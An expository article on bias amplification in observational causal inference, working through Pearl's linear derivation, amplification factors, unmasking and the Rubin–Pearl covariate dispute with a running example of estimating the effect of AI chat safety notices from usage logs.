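# Bias amplification from hidden confounding: when adjusting for more logged covariates worsens estimates of what AI safety interventions do

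## Estimating the effect of a safety intervention from usage logs

Companies that run AI chat systems apply safety interventions to some conversations, such as refusing a request, showing a helpline number under the reply, or handing the conversation to a more cautious model. An analyst estimating whether these interventions reduce harm usually has no experiment, only a usage log with many recorded features that the analysis could include, such as account age, language, app version, and the text of the prompt. Adding a feature can make the estimate worse, although the usual worry is having too few.

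When something missing from the log affects both who receives a safety intervention and whether harm occurs, adjusting for a feature that strongly predicts who received the intervention can increase the error in the estimated effect. Statisticians call this bias amplification. It has long been known in statistics and epidemiology, but it conflicts with the habit, which most analysts learn early, of adjusting for as many covariates as they can.

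### Effects, confounders and adjustment

A treatment is an action that someone can take or withhold for a particular unit at a particular time, such as showing a notice to one user. The outcome is what the analyst measures afterwards, such as the number of harmful requests that the user sends in the following week. *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis* (Rubin, 2008) defines the effect by comparing two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. If a user would send two harmful requests after a notice and three without one, the effect is 2 − 3 = −1. The log records only one of these outcomes, because the user either saw the notice or did not, so the analyst has to estimate the other from different users.

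The borrowing goes wrong when those people differ. Suppose that users who saw a notice average five harmful requests and would have averaged six without it, while users who saw none average three. Comparing the two groups gives +2, as if the notice did harm, although its true effect on the people who saw it is −1. The missing 3 is what Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls selection bias. With A = 1 for users who saw the notice and A = 0 for the rest, it is

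E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0],

the gap that would separate the groups if nobody had seen a notice at all.

A confounder is a variable that produces such a gap by causing both the treatment and the outcome. Distress is an obvious candidate because distressed users write messages that trigger a notice, and they may well send more harmful requests whatever the system shows them. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in logs from a router that sends harder queries to a larger model. A direct comparison of the logged results may make the larger model look worse only because it received harder queries. Most logs from deployed systems have this problem because an earlier policy chose the actions, rather than random assignment.

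A causal diagram puts such assumptions on paper. It draws each variable as a point and each direct cause as an arrow. For the notice the diagram reads

notice ← distress → harm, together with notice → harm.

The analyst wants to estimate only the effect represented by the last arrow, but the association in the log combines that effect with the association from the path through distress. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, often a strong one, that one variable has no direct effect on the other.

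Adjustment is meant to close the unwanted route by comparing treated and untreated cases that have the same value of a covariate. Strictly, a covariate is a variable that the treatment does not affect, such as the age of the account but not the user's reply to the notice. Rubin illustrates adjustment with the statistician William Cochran's comparison of death rates among American men who smoked cigarettes and those who smoked cigars or pipes. The cigarette smokers were younger, which made cigarettes look safer in the raw figures. Cochran divided the men into nine age bands and compared the two groups within each band. Averaged over the bands, the death rate was about 50 percent higher for cigarette smokers, whereas the undivided data had suggested nearly the opposite.

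Grouping users into bands becomes impractical when there are many covariates. Twenty covariates with two values each make more than a million cells, most of them containing one person or nobody. The standard solution is the propensity score, the probability of treatment given the recorded covariates. An analyst who estimates that two users each had a 30 percent chance of seeing a notice can compare them even if one is a new user writing in Spanish and the other is a long-time user writing in English. Matching on the score balances, on average, the covariates that went into it, but doesn't guarantee balance on any others.

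The estimate also requires overlap, which means that the propensity score lies strictly between 0 and 1 for every kind of case. If a filter attaches the notice to every prompt that contains a certain phrase, the score for those prompts is 1, and the log has no similar untreated cases to compare them with.

Adjustment for recorded covariates X recovers the effect if overlap holds and if, among cases with equal X, the treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes:

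Y(a) ⊥ A | X, for a = 0 and a = 1.

Statisticians call this second condition ignorability or unconfoundedness, and social scientists call it selection on observables. Kireyev (2026) states both conditions for *RAW*, a method for measuring from chat logs how users react to refusals. Analysts can check overlap in the data, but they cannot check ignorability that way because it concerns outcomes that never happened and causes that nobody recorded.

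When ignorability fails, the estimate is biased as well as subject to sampling error. Sampling error comes from chance and shrinks as the log grows. For an effect on a standardised scale, it might easily move the estimate by 0.03 with a thousand users and by about 0.001 with a million. Bias is the gap between the true effect and the value the estimate would approach with unlimited data. Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, calls this bias of identification, as opposed to estimation. Frauen and colleagues give an example from model evaluation in which a language model that favours long answers does all the grading, so collecting more grades "only refines the biased estimate". Because usage logs are very large, analysts can easily end up with a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number.

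### Why an experiment is often not available

Random assignment would remove the difficulty because it balances distress between the groups just as it balances account age, even if nobody has recorded either. This is the main advantage of experiments over propensity scores, and Kireyev grants that an experiment remains the better way to learn a population effect when an operator can run one.

Safety interventions are hard to randomise for several reasons. In an experiment on refusals, the model must deliberately comply with some risky requests it would otherwise refuse, which are the ones where complying raises the most serious ethical concerns. Businesses that build products on another company's model use a fixed interface with no setting for how readily the model refuses. Switching providers would also change the model's ability, style, speed and price. And if the question is how a model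 affected its users in 2023, it is too late to run an experiment.

A control group that receives no notice could also put an operator in breach of the law. California's statute on companion chatbots, as reproduced in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, requires operators to take measures that include a referral to a crisis line when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

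Public distaste for experiments may be a weaker obstacle than it seems. An article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* proposed that people object to experiments comparing two policies even when they object to neither policy. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) found a flaw in the article's statistics. After correcting it, they found no aversion in the seven of the original nine scenarios that they tested. Their own studies suggest that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike its worst condition. This is only modestly reassuring for someone who wants to test a crisis notice, because people could still dislike the experiment as much as they dislike leaving out the notice.

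### The advice to adjust for everything recorded beforehand

The analyst must then choose which logged covariates to adjust for. The most common advice is to adjust for all those that date from before the treatment. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, calls this the pretreatment criterion and explains why it seems reasonable. Any common cause of treatment and outcome must come before the treatment. The analyst seldom knows which logged variables are common causes, and adjusting for every pretreatment variable avoids having to guess. The criterion excludes variables from after the treatment because they may lie on the path by which the treatment works, and adjusting for them would then block part of the effect.

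Paul Rosenbaum, who introduced the propensity score with Rubin, supported this advice. He wrote that an analyst has, in principle, "little or no reason to avoid adjustment for a true covariate", meaning a variable that describes subjects before treatment. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (Ding, VanderWeele and Robins, 2017) quotes the sentence in that form. *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis* (Pearl, 2009), a letter against the practice, quotes a stronger version without "little or". The reasoning is that the treatment cannot have changed such a variable, so holding it equal cannot hide any of the treatment's effect.

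Rubin gave further reasons for adjusting for as many pre-treatment covariates as possible. Randomisation balances every characteristic that people had before treatment, so an observational study that aims to imitate an experiment should balance as many of them as it can. Adjustment also makes the study's assumptions easier to accept. It is easier to believe that users with and without a notice are alike among accounts of the same age, in the same language, after similar prompts, than that they are alike in general. In Rubin's words, as Ding and colleagues quote them, "the more conditional an assumption, the more generally acceptable it is". Rubin also appealed to Bayesian statistics, which he read as telling the analyst to condition on every observed value, and dismissed the selective omission of covariates as "nonscientific ad hockery".

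Rubin asks analysts to do more than add variables to a regression. Before looking at any outcomes, they should find out who decided on the treatment and what information those people had. If the covariates behind those decisions are missing or badly measured, Rubin usually recommends finding other data, since "no amount of fancy analysis can salvage an inadequate data base". Rubin cites favourably a study of breast cancer surgery by the US government's audit office. The investigators asked physicians how women and surgeons chose between operations and listed about twenty covariates, all of which were in the cancer registry. Chat logs rarely contain all the covariates an analyst needs, because they record a lot about prompts and accounts but almost nothing about why someone is typing at three in the morning.

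*Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) still describes adjustment for pre-treatment covariates as the typical procedure for analysts who work with potential outcomes. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, defended the practice quantitatively, but against an objection other than bias amplification. They studied covariates that are the common effect of two hidden causes, one of which influences the treatment and the other the outcome. Adjusting for such a covariate can create bias where there was none. In linear models they found this bias small compared with ordinary confounding, and they concluded that conditioning on a given covariate is generally the better choice.

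When usage logs leave some confounding hidden, adjusting for a variable that affects the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome can amplify the bias. This warning now appears in teaching material such as the *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* (2025).

### A running example

Take a company whose app shows safety notices in some conversations. Each row of the analyst's data is one user in one month.

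| Symbol | Role | Meaning | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | treatment | share of the user's conversations that month that carried a safety notice | yes |
| Y | outcome | harm score for the user's later conversations | yes |
| U | hidden confounder | the user's distress | no |
| Z | covariate | how long the notice feature had been live for the user's app version | yes |

All four variables are standardised, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and all relations are linear:

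A = 0.8 Z + 0.3 U + e₁

Y = −0.10 A + 0.4 U + e₂

The terms e₁ and e₂ stand for everything else that affects A and Y, and they are unrelated to Z, to U and to each other. The numbers are invented. The model has the same form as the one Pearl uses to derive bias amplification.

The true effect is the −0.10 in the second equation. Raising a user's share of conversations with notices by one standard deviation lowers the later harm score by 0.10 standard deviations, so the notices help a little. A user one standard deviation more distressed than average sees notices in a larger share of conversations (by 0.3 standard deviations) and, at the same share, has a higher harm score (by 0.4 standard deviations).

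The covariate Z comes from the way the company released the feature, one app version after another. People whose version had carried it for months saw many more notices than people whose version got it last week, so Z has a large coefficient, 0.8. Z therefore accounts for 0.8² = 0.64 of the variance in A and distress for 0.3² = 0.09, which leaves 0.27 for everything else. The example assumes that app version is unrelated to distress and affects later harm only through the notices, which makes Z an instrument. The diagram therefore has four arrows (Z → A, U → A, U → Y and A → Y) and none from Z to U or from Z to Y. Real releases may well violate the assumption, since people who never update their phones could differ from people who do.

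Z belongs in the analysis under the pretreatment criterion because the log records it and the release schedule fixed it before any of the month's notices appeared. Z also predicts the treatment far better than any other recorded variable. The analyst can regress Y on A alone or on A and Z together. Both regressions omit U, so neither estimate will converge to −0.10, however many users the log holds.

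## How adjusting for a pure predictor of treatment enlarges bias

Because the model is linear and standardised, a few lines of algebra give the limits of both regressions. Pearl writes c₀ for the true treatment effect, c₁ and c₂ for the hidden confounder's effects on the treatment and the outcome, and c₃ for the instrument's effect on the treatment. In the running example, c₀ = −0.10, c₁ = 0.3, c₂ = 0.4 and c₃ = 0.8.

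### Pearl's derivation

With standardised variables, the slope from regressing Y on A alone is the average of the product AY. Multiplying the outcome equation by A and averaging gives

E(AY) = c₀E(A²) + c₂E(AU) + E(Ae₂) = c₀ + c₁c₂.

Here E(A²) = 1, E(Ae₂) = 0, and E(AU) = c₁ because distress is unrelated to everything else that drives the notices. The unadjusted bias is therefore c₁c₂ = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The estimate converges to −0.10 + 0.12 = +0.02, from which an analyst would conclude that the notices have almost no effect.

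Now add Z to the regression. Among users with given values of A and Z, the expected outcome is

E(Y | A, Z) = c₀A + c₂E(U | A, Z).

Z has no term of its own because app version affects later harm only through the notices. The slope on A is then c₀ plus c₂ times some number β, where β measures how much more distressed a user is likely to be, per extra unit of notices, among users on the same version. To find β, regress U on both variables:

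U = βA + αZ + ε.

Nobody could run this regression, since the log has no U, but the model fixes its coefficients. Least squares makes ε uncorrelated with A and with Z. Multiplying through by Z and averaging, then doing the same with A, gives two equations:

0 = βc₃ + α

c₁ = β + αc₃

The left side of the upper equation is zero because version and distress are unrelated. It follows that α = −βc₃, and substituting this into the lower equation gives c₁ = β(1 − c₃²). So

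β = c₁/(1 − c₃²), and the adjusted bias is c₂β = c₁c₂/(1 − c₃²).

In the example, the denominator is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The bias becomes 0.12/0.36 = 0.333, and the estimate converges to −0.10 + 0.333 = +0.233. The adjustment therefore makes a notice that reduces harm look plainly harmful, when it had looked neutral before.

Adjusting for Z can also reverse the sign of an estimate whose sign was correct. If the true effect were −0.20, the regression without Z would converge to −0.08 and the one with Z to +0.13. Pearl points out that adjusting for an instrument can produce such a reversal as easily as adjusting for a confounder can. Most analysts who saw one would conclude that Z had revealed the original association to be confounded.

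### What adjustment removes

The variance in notices comes from the release schedule (0.64), distress (0.09) and everything else (0.27). *Do Instrumental Variables Belong in Propensity Scores?* (Bhattacharya and Vogt, 2007) calls the part of the variation that is unrelated to the outcome's other causes "good" and the rest "bad". Before adjustment, 91 percent of the variation is good. Holding the release schedule, Z, equal removes 0.64, all of it good, and leaves 0.36. Distress still contributes 0.09, which is now a quarter of the remaining variation.

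Some users saw notices in an unusually large share of their conversations. If the analyst ignores app versions, the most likely explanation is that these users' versions had carried the feature for a long time. Version can't explain differences between users on the same version, so distress becomes a more likely explanation. In the algebra, the expected difference in distress between two users one standard deviation apart in notices rises from 0.3 to 0.83 when both use the same version.

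Pearl gives a simpler case, in which the treatment is U + Z and both causes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among units whose treatment equals x (for x up to 1), U ranges from 0 to x and averages x/2. But if two units have the same Z, a difference of x in treatment means a difference of x in U, twice the difference in average U when Z is allowed to vary.

Stokes, Steele and Shrier (2020), in *Causal Simulation Experiments*, explain the same effect with a scatter plot. Adjusting a linear regression for Z is equivalent to plotting the part of Y that Z does not predict against the part of A that Z does not predict. The points move closer together horizontally because Z accounted for much of the variation in treatment. Their vertical spread hardly changes, and the hidden confounder contributes as much to it as before. The fitted line is therefore steeper, because it covers the same rise over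 a shorter run.

The word "amplification" is slightly misleading about where the extra bias comes from. *A First Course in Causal Inference* analyses the model without standardising the treatment. Let a be the coefficient of the instrument on the treatment, b that of the hidden confounder on the treatment, and c that of the confounder on the outcome, with every underlying source of variation having variance 1. The unadjusted bias is bc/(a² + b² + 1) and the adjusted bias is bc/(b² + 1). The adjusted bias does not depend on a, although the textbook says it grows with a. A stronger instrument reduces the unadjusted bias, and adjusting for the instrument removes that reduction.

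Suppose the company had released the notice feature to every version on the same day. Z would then not vary, the variance of A would be 0.36, and the plain regression of Y on A would have a bias of 0.12/0.36, or 0.333, the same as when the analyst adjusts for Z. The staggered release worked as a partial experiment because it varied which users received notices for reasons unrelated to their distress, and adjusting for Z removes that variation. Ding and colleagues observe more generally that a study is more like a randomised experiment if it does not adjust for the instrument.

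### The amplification factor

The quantity 1 − c₃² is the share of treatment variance that remains after adjustment. If an analyst adjusts for several instruments that together explain a share R² of the variance in treatment, the linear result becomes

adjusted bias = unadjusted bias × 1/(1 − R²).

Bhattacharya and Vogt derived it in this form for a binary treatment, with the propensity score as a covariate in the regression. R² is then the squared correlation between the treatment and the score. Stokes and colleagues stress that the factor depends on the share of variance explained, so a covariate with a large coefficient does not necessarily amplify bias much. A setting that triggers a notice in every conversation would have a very large coefficient, but if only one user in ten thousand switches it on, adjusting for it will barely change the bias.

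The table applies the factor to the running example, keeping the unadjusted bias at 0.12 and the true effect at −0.10. Its last column is √(1/(1 − R²)), the multiple by which sampling error grows when the covariates predict little of the outcome.

| R² | Amplification factor | Bias after adjustment | Estimate after adjustment | Sampling error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.16 | +0.06 | 1.15 |
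| 0.50 | 2 | 0.24 | +0.14 | 1.41 |
| 0.64 (the example) | 2.78 | 0.33 | +0.23 | 1.67 |
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.60 | +0.50 | 2.24 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.20 | +1.10 | 3.16 |

Raising the R² of the treatment model from 0 to 0.5 doubles the bias, and so does raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. Improving a model of who gets treated therefore adds the most bias when the model is already accurate. Wooldridge (2016), in *Should instrumental variables be used as matching variables?*, proved that adjusting for a propensity score built from instruments gives the largest bias of any regression-type estimator. This makes sense because the score is the function of the instruments that best predicts treatment, so it has the highest R².

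An analyst can measure R² by regressing the treatment on the covariates. According to *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), the amplifying part of the bias depends only on that observable regression, even when the true relation between covariates and treatment is not linear. The rest depends on how strongly the hidden confounder affects the outcome and how much of the confounder the covariates fail to capture, neither of which can be measured from the logs. In the example, the analyst can know that adjusting for version multiplies the bias by 2.78, but can't learn the size of the unadjusted bias from the log alone. If it were 0.01, adjustment would raise it to about 0.028, a trivial increase.

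Sampling error grows too, because the estimate now uses less of the variation in treatment. With a thousand users, the standard error in the example rises from about 0.032 to 0.052. With a million, it rises from 0.0010 to 0.0016, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.230 to 0.237, far from −0.10.

In a simulation by Bhattacharya and Vogt, whenever there was hidden confounding, adjusting for the instrument made the intervals wider, yet they contained the true effect less often. The differences were small with the weak instrument. The true effect was 0.5, and the simulation drew 2,000 datasets of 100 observations for each combination of instrument strength and hidden-confounding strength.

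Bhattacharya and Vogt also used data from the Tennessee STAR experiment, which began in 1985 and randomly assigned children entering kindergarten to small or regular classes. By third grade, 11 percent of the small-class group were in regular classes and 16 percent of the regular-class group were in small ones. Kindergarten assignment had a correlation of 0.69 with third-grade class size, which implies an R² of 0.48 and an increase in bias by a factor of 1.9. The estimated gain in reading score from a small third-grade class was 6.00 points when they adjusted only for demographic covariates, and 2.97 when they added a propensity score containing the kindergarten assignment. An estimate that used the random assignment as an instrument put the gain at 8.73. If the instrumental estimate is right, the bias grew from 2.73 points to 5.76, a factor of 2.1.

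Bhattacharya and Vogt anticipate the objection that no researcher would overlook a randomisation. That may be fair for a famous school experiment, but an analyst of usage logs could easily overlook a release schedule, which looks like any other column of metadata. In Bhattacharya and Vogt's other dataset, on heart catheters in intensive care, the instrument was weak. Weekday admission had a correlation of only 0.057 with receiving a catheter, and adjusting for it moved the estimated effect on 60-day mortality from 0.076 to 0.074.

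### Why an instrument looks like a confounder

Z shows all four signs of confounding that Pearl lists: it precedes the treatment, is related to the treatment, is related to the outcome, and is still related to the outcome among units with equal treatment. In the running example, Z has a correlation of 0.8 with A. Its correlation with Y is 0.8 × (−0.10) = −0.08, because longer-established versions show more notices and the notices reduce harm.

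The fourth sign is the misleading one. In the regression with both variables, Z has a coefficient of c₂α = −0.267, although it affects harm only through A. A user on a long-established version will see many notices without being especially distressed, so a user who sees just as many on a recent version is probably more distressed. At equal A, then, users on older versions are less distressed and go on to do less harm. With only a thousand users, this coefficient would be about five standard errors from zero.

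Another common check is to add a covariate and keep it if the estimate changes. Here, adding Z changes the estimate from +0.02 to +0.233, so this check would also lead an analyst to keep Z.

More data would not help. Pearl (2013), in *Linear Models*, obtains the adjusted slope directly from the three correlations that the log contains:

(r_AY − r_ZY · r_AZ)/(1 − r_AZ²) = (0.02 + 0.08 × 0.8)/0.36 = 0.233.

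Those same correlations fit a world with no hidden confounder at all, in which Z is an ordinary confounder and

Y = 0.233 A − 0.267 Z + e.

In that world the notices do increase harm, older app versions are safer, and adjusting for Z is right. Both worlds give correlations of 0.8, 0.02 and −0.08, so no test on A, Y and Z can tell them apart. The analyst has to learn from people at the company or from release records whether users on different versions would have behaved alike without the notices. Bhattacharya and Vogt likewise conclude that the evidence about instruments in general comes from knowing how units came to be treated.

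### Biases that adjustment does not amplify

If either c₁ or c₂ is zero, the bias is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 2.78. This would happen if distress raised the number of notices but had no influence on later harm, or the reverse. Both regressions would then converge to −0.10, and adjusting for Z would only make the estimate less precise. (In some non-linear models, adjusting for an instrument can introduce bias where there was none, but only if the unadjusted bias is zero through a coincidence of the formulas, not because the confounder lacks one of its two effects.) This is why following the advice to adjust for everything, instruments included, adds no bias when the recorded covariates capture all the confounding.

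Leaving out part of the data can have the same effect as adjusting. Epidemiologists sometimes exclude people who had no chance of being exposed, and *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* points out that the reason they had no chance may be an instrument. In that case, excluding them adds no bias if the analyst has dealt with all the confounding, but it can amplify the bias from any confounding that remains. An analyst of safety notices might well restrict Z in this way by dropping every user whose app version could not yet display a notice, since doing so looks like routine data cleaning.

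Pearl found that adjusting for a pure predictor of treatment does not amplify bias that arises from how units enter the data. Pearl calls this selection bias, which here means something narrower than the gap between treated and untreated users described earlier. Suppose there is no hidden confounder, but the analyst sees only accounts that moderators reviewed, and both notices and later harm make a review more likely. Reviewed accounts with few notices tend to have been reviewed because of their harm, so notices and harm would be associated among reviewed accounts even if notices had no effect on harm.

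For a linear version, let S be a standardised score for how likely an account is to be reviewed, with coefficients of 0.3 on notices and 0.5 on harm. At a fixed S, the slope of Y on A is −0.232 instead of −0.10, a bias of −0.132. Adjusting for Z as well leaves the slope at −0.232, however well Z predicts the notices. Z affects harm and review only through A, so it carries no further information about Y once A and S are fixed. This follows only from the arrows in the diagram, so it also holds for non-linear relations.

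Only what Pearl calls pure selection bias is immune to amplification. If the reasons for exclusion include hidden causes of the treatment, part of the bias is confounding, and adjusting for Z amplifies that part. Suppose distress affects only the notices and hostility affects only later harm, but both distressed and hostile users tend to delete their chat histories. Among the histories that survive, distress and hostility are no longer independent, which opens a path from notices through distress and hostility to harm. Pearl tells the two kinds of bias apart by asking whether randomising the treatment would have removed the bias. Randomised notices would not depend on distress, so the bias from deleted histories would disappear, but the bias from looking only at reviewed accounts would remain.

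### Origins of the result and the dispute with Rubin

Economists found this effect before Pearl did. Heckman and Navarro-Lozano's *Using Matching, Instrumental Variables and Control Functions to Estimate Economic Choice Models* gives numerical examples in which adding a strong predictor of treatment with little relation to the outcome generally increased the bias. Wooldridge proved the linear result in a 2006 technical report that appeared in a journal ten years later. Bhattacharya and Vogt reached it independently in a 2007 working paper. Pearl presented the derivation above at a 2010 conference on uncertainty in artificial intelligence.

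By then Pearl and Rubin were already arguing about a different kind of covariate. In 2008 Ian Shrier asked Rubin in a letter to *Statistics in Medicine* whether propensity scores could increase bias. His example was a covariate that is the common effect of two hidden causes, a case that Ding and Miratrix later found to be usually minor. Rubin thought this case was rare, like "trying to balance a multidimensional cone on its tip". Pearl replied that it doesn't depend on finely balanced numbers, but conceded that adjusting for such a covariate can raise or lower the total bias. The case against adjusting for everything is stronger for instruments, because in a linear model with hidden confounding, adjusting for an instrument never lowers the bias.

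Gelman (2009), a former student of Rubin's, tried to mediate in *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference*. He supposed that Pearl had in mind analyses in which several errors happen to cancel, so that correcting one makes the total worse. Gelman accepted that this could happen but was wary of making it a principle. He wrote, "I'd rather control for all the pre-treatment predictors that I can", and would then try to account for whatever problems remain. His explanation does not fit instruments, because the running example has only one bias and adjusting for the instrument still nearly triples that bias.

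Gelman's remedy is sounder than the diagnosis. A model that includes Z and also represents the hidden confounder could in principle correct for the amplified bias, if the analyst has outside information about the confounder or knows that Z is an instrument. In *Resolution of a Debate on Covariate Selection in Causal Inference*, Pearl (2009) accepted something close to this: a Bayesian analysis that properly encodes the causal assumptions need not exclude any measurement in advance. Propensity scores encode no such assumptions. For these, Pearl wrote that everyone now agreed on screening variables first, because some are guaranteed to increase bias, but he admitted that such variables are hard to identify in practice.

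It is uncertain how far Rubin ever disagreed about instruments. He advised looking for other data when key covariates are missing, which would rule out many of the analyses in which amplification matters. Gelman said that Rubin and the economists Joshua Angrist and Guido Imbens do not suggest putting an instrument into a propensity score, a remark Pearl quoted with approval on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. Published advice was less careful, and Pearl's 2010 paper cites a 2007 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that told investigators to include predictors of treatment whether or not they predict the outcome. It also cites a 2001 paper in which Imbens and a co-author selected covariates for their correlation with the treatment.

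## When the covariate is itself a confounder

Unlike most columns in a usage log, the release schedule Z affects later harm only through the notices. Suppose instead that the app released the feature to everyone at once and shows notices mainly to users with a high moderation score M, which the company computes from each user's conversations in the previous month. These users are also more likely to have harmful conversations later, with or without notices, so M is itself a confounder.

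Let M take the place of Z, with the same effect on the notices and an effect c₄ on harm:

A = 0.8 M + 0.3 U + e₁

Y = −0.10 A + c₄ M + 0.4 U + e₂

We assume for now that the moderation score, M, is unrelated to distress, U. This is implausible, but it lets us examine the two sources of bias separately.

### Removing one bias and amplifying the other

The unadjusted estimate now converges to c₀ + c₁c₂ + c₃c₄. Distress still contributes c₁c₂ = 0.12 to the bias, and the moderation score contributes c₃c₄. Adjusting for M eliminates c₃c₄ but, like adjusting for Z, amplifies the bias from distress to c₁c₂/(1 − c₃²) = 0.333. The bias after adjustment doesn't depend on c₄, which affects only the unadjusted estimate.

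| Effect of M on harm (c₄) | M's own bias | Total bias before adjustment | Bias after adjustment | Estimate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (an instrument) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.333 | +0.02, +0.233 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.333 | +0.10, +0.233 |
| 0.267 | 0.213 | 0.333 | 0.333 | +0.233, +0.233 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.333 | +0.34, +0.233 |

In *Bias Amplification and Bias Unmasking*, Middleton, Scott and colleagues (2016) use separate terms for the bias from omitting the covariate, the bias from the hidden confounder, and the net amplification, which is the hidden confounder's bias times R²/(1 − R²). In the example, the net amplification is 0.12 × 0.64/0.36 = 0.213. Adjusting for M therefore removes 0.8c₄ of bias and adds 0.213, so it increases total bias when c₄ is 0.1 and reduces it when c₄ is 0.4.

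The two amounts are equal at c₄ = 0.267. Pearl derived the general condition for a covariate to reduce bias when all the coefficients are positive:

c₄/c₃ ≥ c₁c₂/(1 − c₃²).

The right-hand side is the bias after adjustment, 0.333 here, so M has to affect harm at least a third as strongly as it affects the notices. This condition gets harder to meet as c₃ approaches 1, because the right-hand side grows without limit. Pearl concludes that the best predictors of treatment are also the most dangerous amplifiers.

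The break-even row of the table shows that an analyst who keeps a covariate only if adding it changes the estimate can miss a confounder. With c₄ = 0.267, both regressions converge to +0.233, and the moderation score M has a coefficient of zero in the second. M is responsible for a bias of 0.213, but adjusting for it removes that bias and increases another by the same amount. Seeing no change in the estimate, the analyst would naturally conclude that M is not a confounder.

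A near-instrument is a covariate that strongly affects the treatment but only weakly affects the outcome by other routes. The score with c₄ = 0.1 is an example. In a simulated dataset of 1,000 cases, Stokes and colleagues found that adjusting for a near-instrument increased the bias by about 65 percent, even though the covariate lay on a confounding path.

### How much hidden confounding it takes

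Pearl's condition compares coefficients. Steiner and Kim (2016), in *The Mechanics of Omitted Variable Bias*, put it in terms of the biases themselves, which makes it easier to judge how worried to be. When both biases have the same sign, adjusting for the covariate increases the total if

(hidden confounder's bias)/(covariate's own bias) > (1 − c₃²)/c₃².

At c₃ = 0.9 the threshold is 0.23. A covariate that strong might be responsible for 81 percent of the total bias, and adjusting for it would remove all of that, yet the analyst would be no better off, because the other 19 percent would grow by a factor of 5.26. At c₃ = 0.1 the hidden confounder's bias would have to be 99 times the covariate's own. (The article prints 101, but its formula gives 99.)

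These numbers partly reconcile the advice to adjust for everything with Pearl's warning. A covariate with an effect of 0.1 explains one percent of the variance in treatment. If it has any noticeable effect on the outcome, adjusting for it will almost certainly help when the biases share a sign. The disagreement is about the few logged columns that predict an intervention as strongly as M does.

This also applies to large sets of weak covariates, since sixty-four unrelated covariates with an effect of 0.1 each explain as much of the variation in the treatment as one with an effect of 0.8. Stokes and colleagues give a version of the threshold for sets of covariates. When the biases are in the same direction, adjustment increases the total bias if R²/(1 − R²) exceeds the ratio of the covariates' bias to the hidden confounder's bias. At an R² of 0.64, adjustment reduces the total bias only if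 the covariates' bias is more than 1.78 times the hidden confounder's. The analyst can calculate the 1.78 from the log but has to judge the ratio of the biases from other knowledge.

In practice, analysts are usually deciding whether to add one more covariate to a regression that already has several. Middleton and colleagues show that the extra amplification is (1 − R²) without the new covariate divided by (1 − R²) with it. If the existing covariates explain half the variance in notices and adding the moderation score raises this to 80 percent, the remaining hidden bias is multiplied by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The existing covariates have already doubled that bias, so it ends up five times its original size.

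The more strongly the hidden confounder affects the treatment, the less room there is for amplification. In the running example, distress would contribute the same 0.12 if its effect were 0.8 on notices and 0.15 on harm. But it would then account for 64 percent of the variance in notices, leaving at most 36 percent for covariates unrelated to it, so the amplification factor could not exceed 1/0.64, or 1.56. With the original coefficients, the factor could reach 1/0.09, or 11.1. Stokes and colleagues make the general point that a hidden confounder leaves more room for amplification when it is mainly a strong cause of the outcome than when it is mainly a strong cause of the treatment. This is a concern for safety notices, because a user's state of mind plausibly influences what the user does much more than what a filter detects.

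### Biases of opposite sign

So far, the moderation score and distress have both made the notices look worse than they are. Other covariates may bias the estimate in the opposite direction. One example is W, the share of a user's conversations that concern clinical topics. Nurses and psychology students often mention self-harm, so they trigger many notices, but they seldom go on to make harmful requests. In this example, W is unrelated to distress and has an effect of 0.3 on notices and −0.3 on harm, and Z and M are left out of the model.

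W's own bias is 0.3 × (−0.3) = −0.09, which cancels most of the 0.12 from distress. The unadjusted estimate therefore converges to −0.07, not far from the true −0.10. Adjusting for W removes the −0.09 and amplifies the bias from distress to 0.12/0.91 = 0.132, so the estimate moves to +0.03 and has the wrong sign. Amplification accounts for only 0.012 of the change, and the other 0.09 comes from removing a bias that had offset the one from distress.

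Middleton and colleagues call this unmasking and consider it in some cases more insidious than amplification. An analyst can see the risk of amplification by measuring R², but has no such warning of unmasking. If W had an effect of only 0.15 on notices but −0.6 on harm, its own bias would again be −0.09 and the amplification factor would be a negligible 1.02, yet adjusting for W would still raise the bias from 0.03 to 0.123. The covariate's share of the treatment can be very small, but it can't be zero, because a covariate unrelated to the treatment has no bias of its own to offset other bias. Middleton and colleagues' statement that unmasking can happen even when the covariate explains none of the treatment is therefore wrong if taken literally.

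Steiner and Kim find a much lower threshold when the two biases offset each other. If the hidden confounder's bias is larger than the covariate's own bias, adjusting for the covariate always increases the total bias. If it is smaller, adjustment increases the total bias once the ratio of the hidden bias to the covariate's own bias exceeds (1 − c₃²)/(2 − c₃²), which is never more than one half.

| Covariate's effect on treatment | Amplification factor | Threshold, biases in the same direction | Threshold, biases in opposite directions |
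|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 99 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

As the first row shows, adjusting for a weak predictor of treatment is nearly always safe if the two biases have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, adjusting makes the estimate worse whenever the hidden bias is more than half the size of the bias from the covariate.

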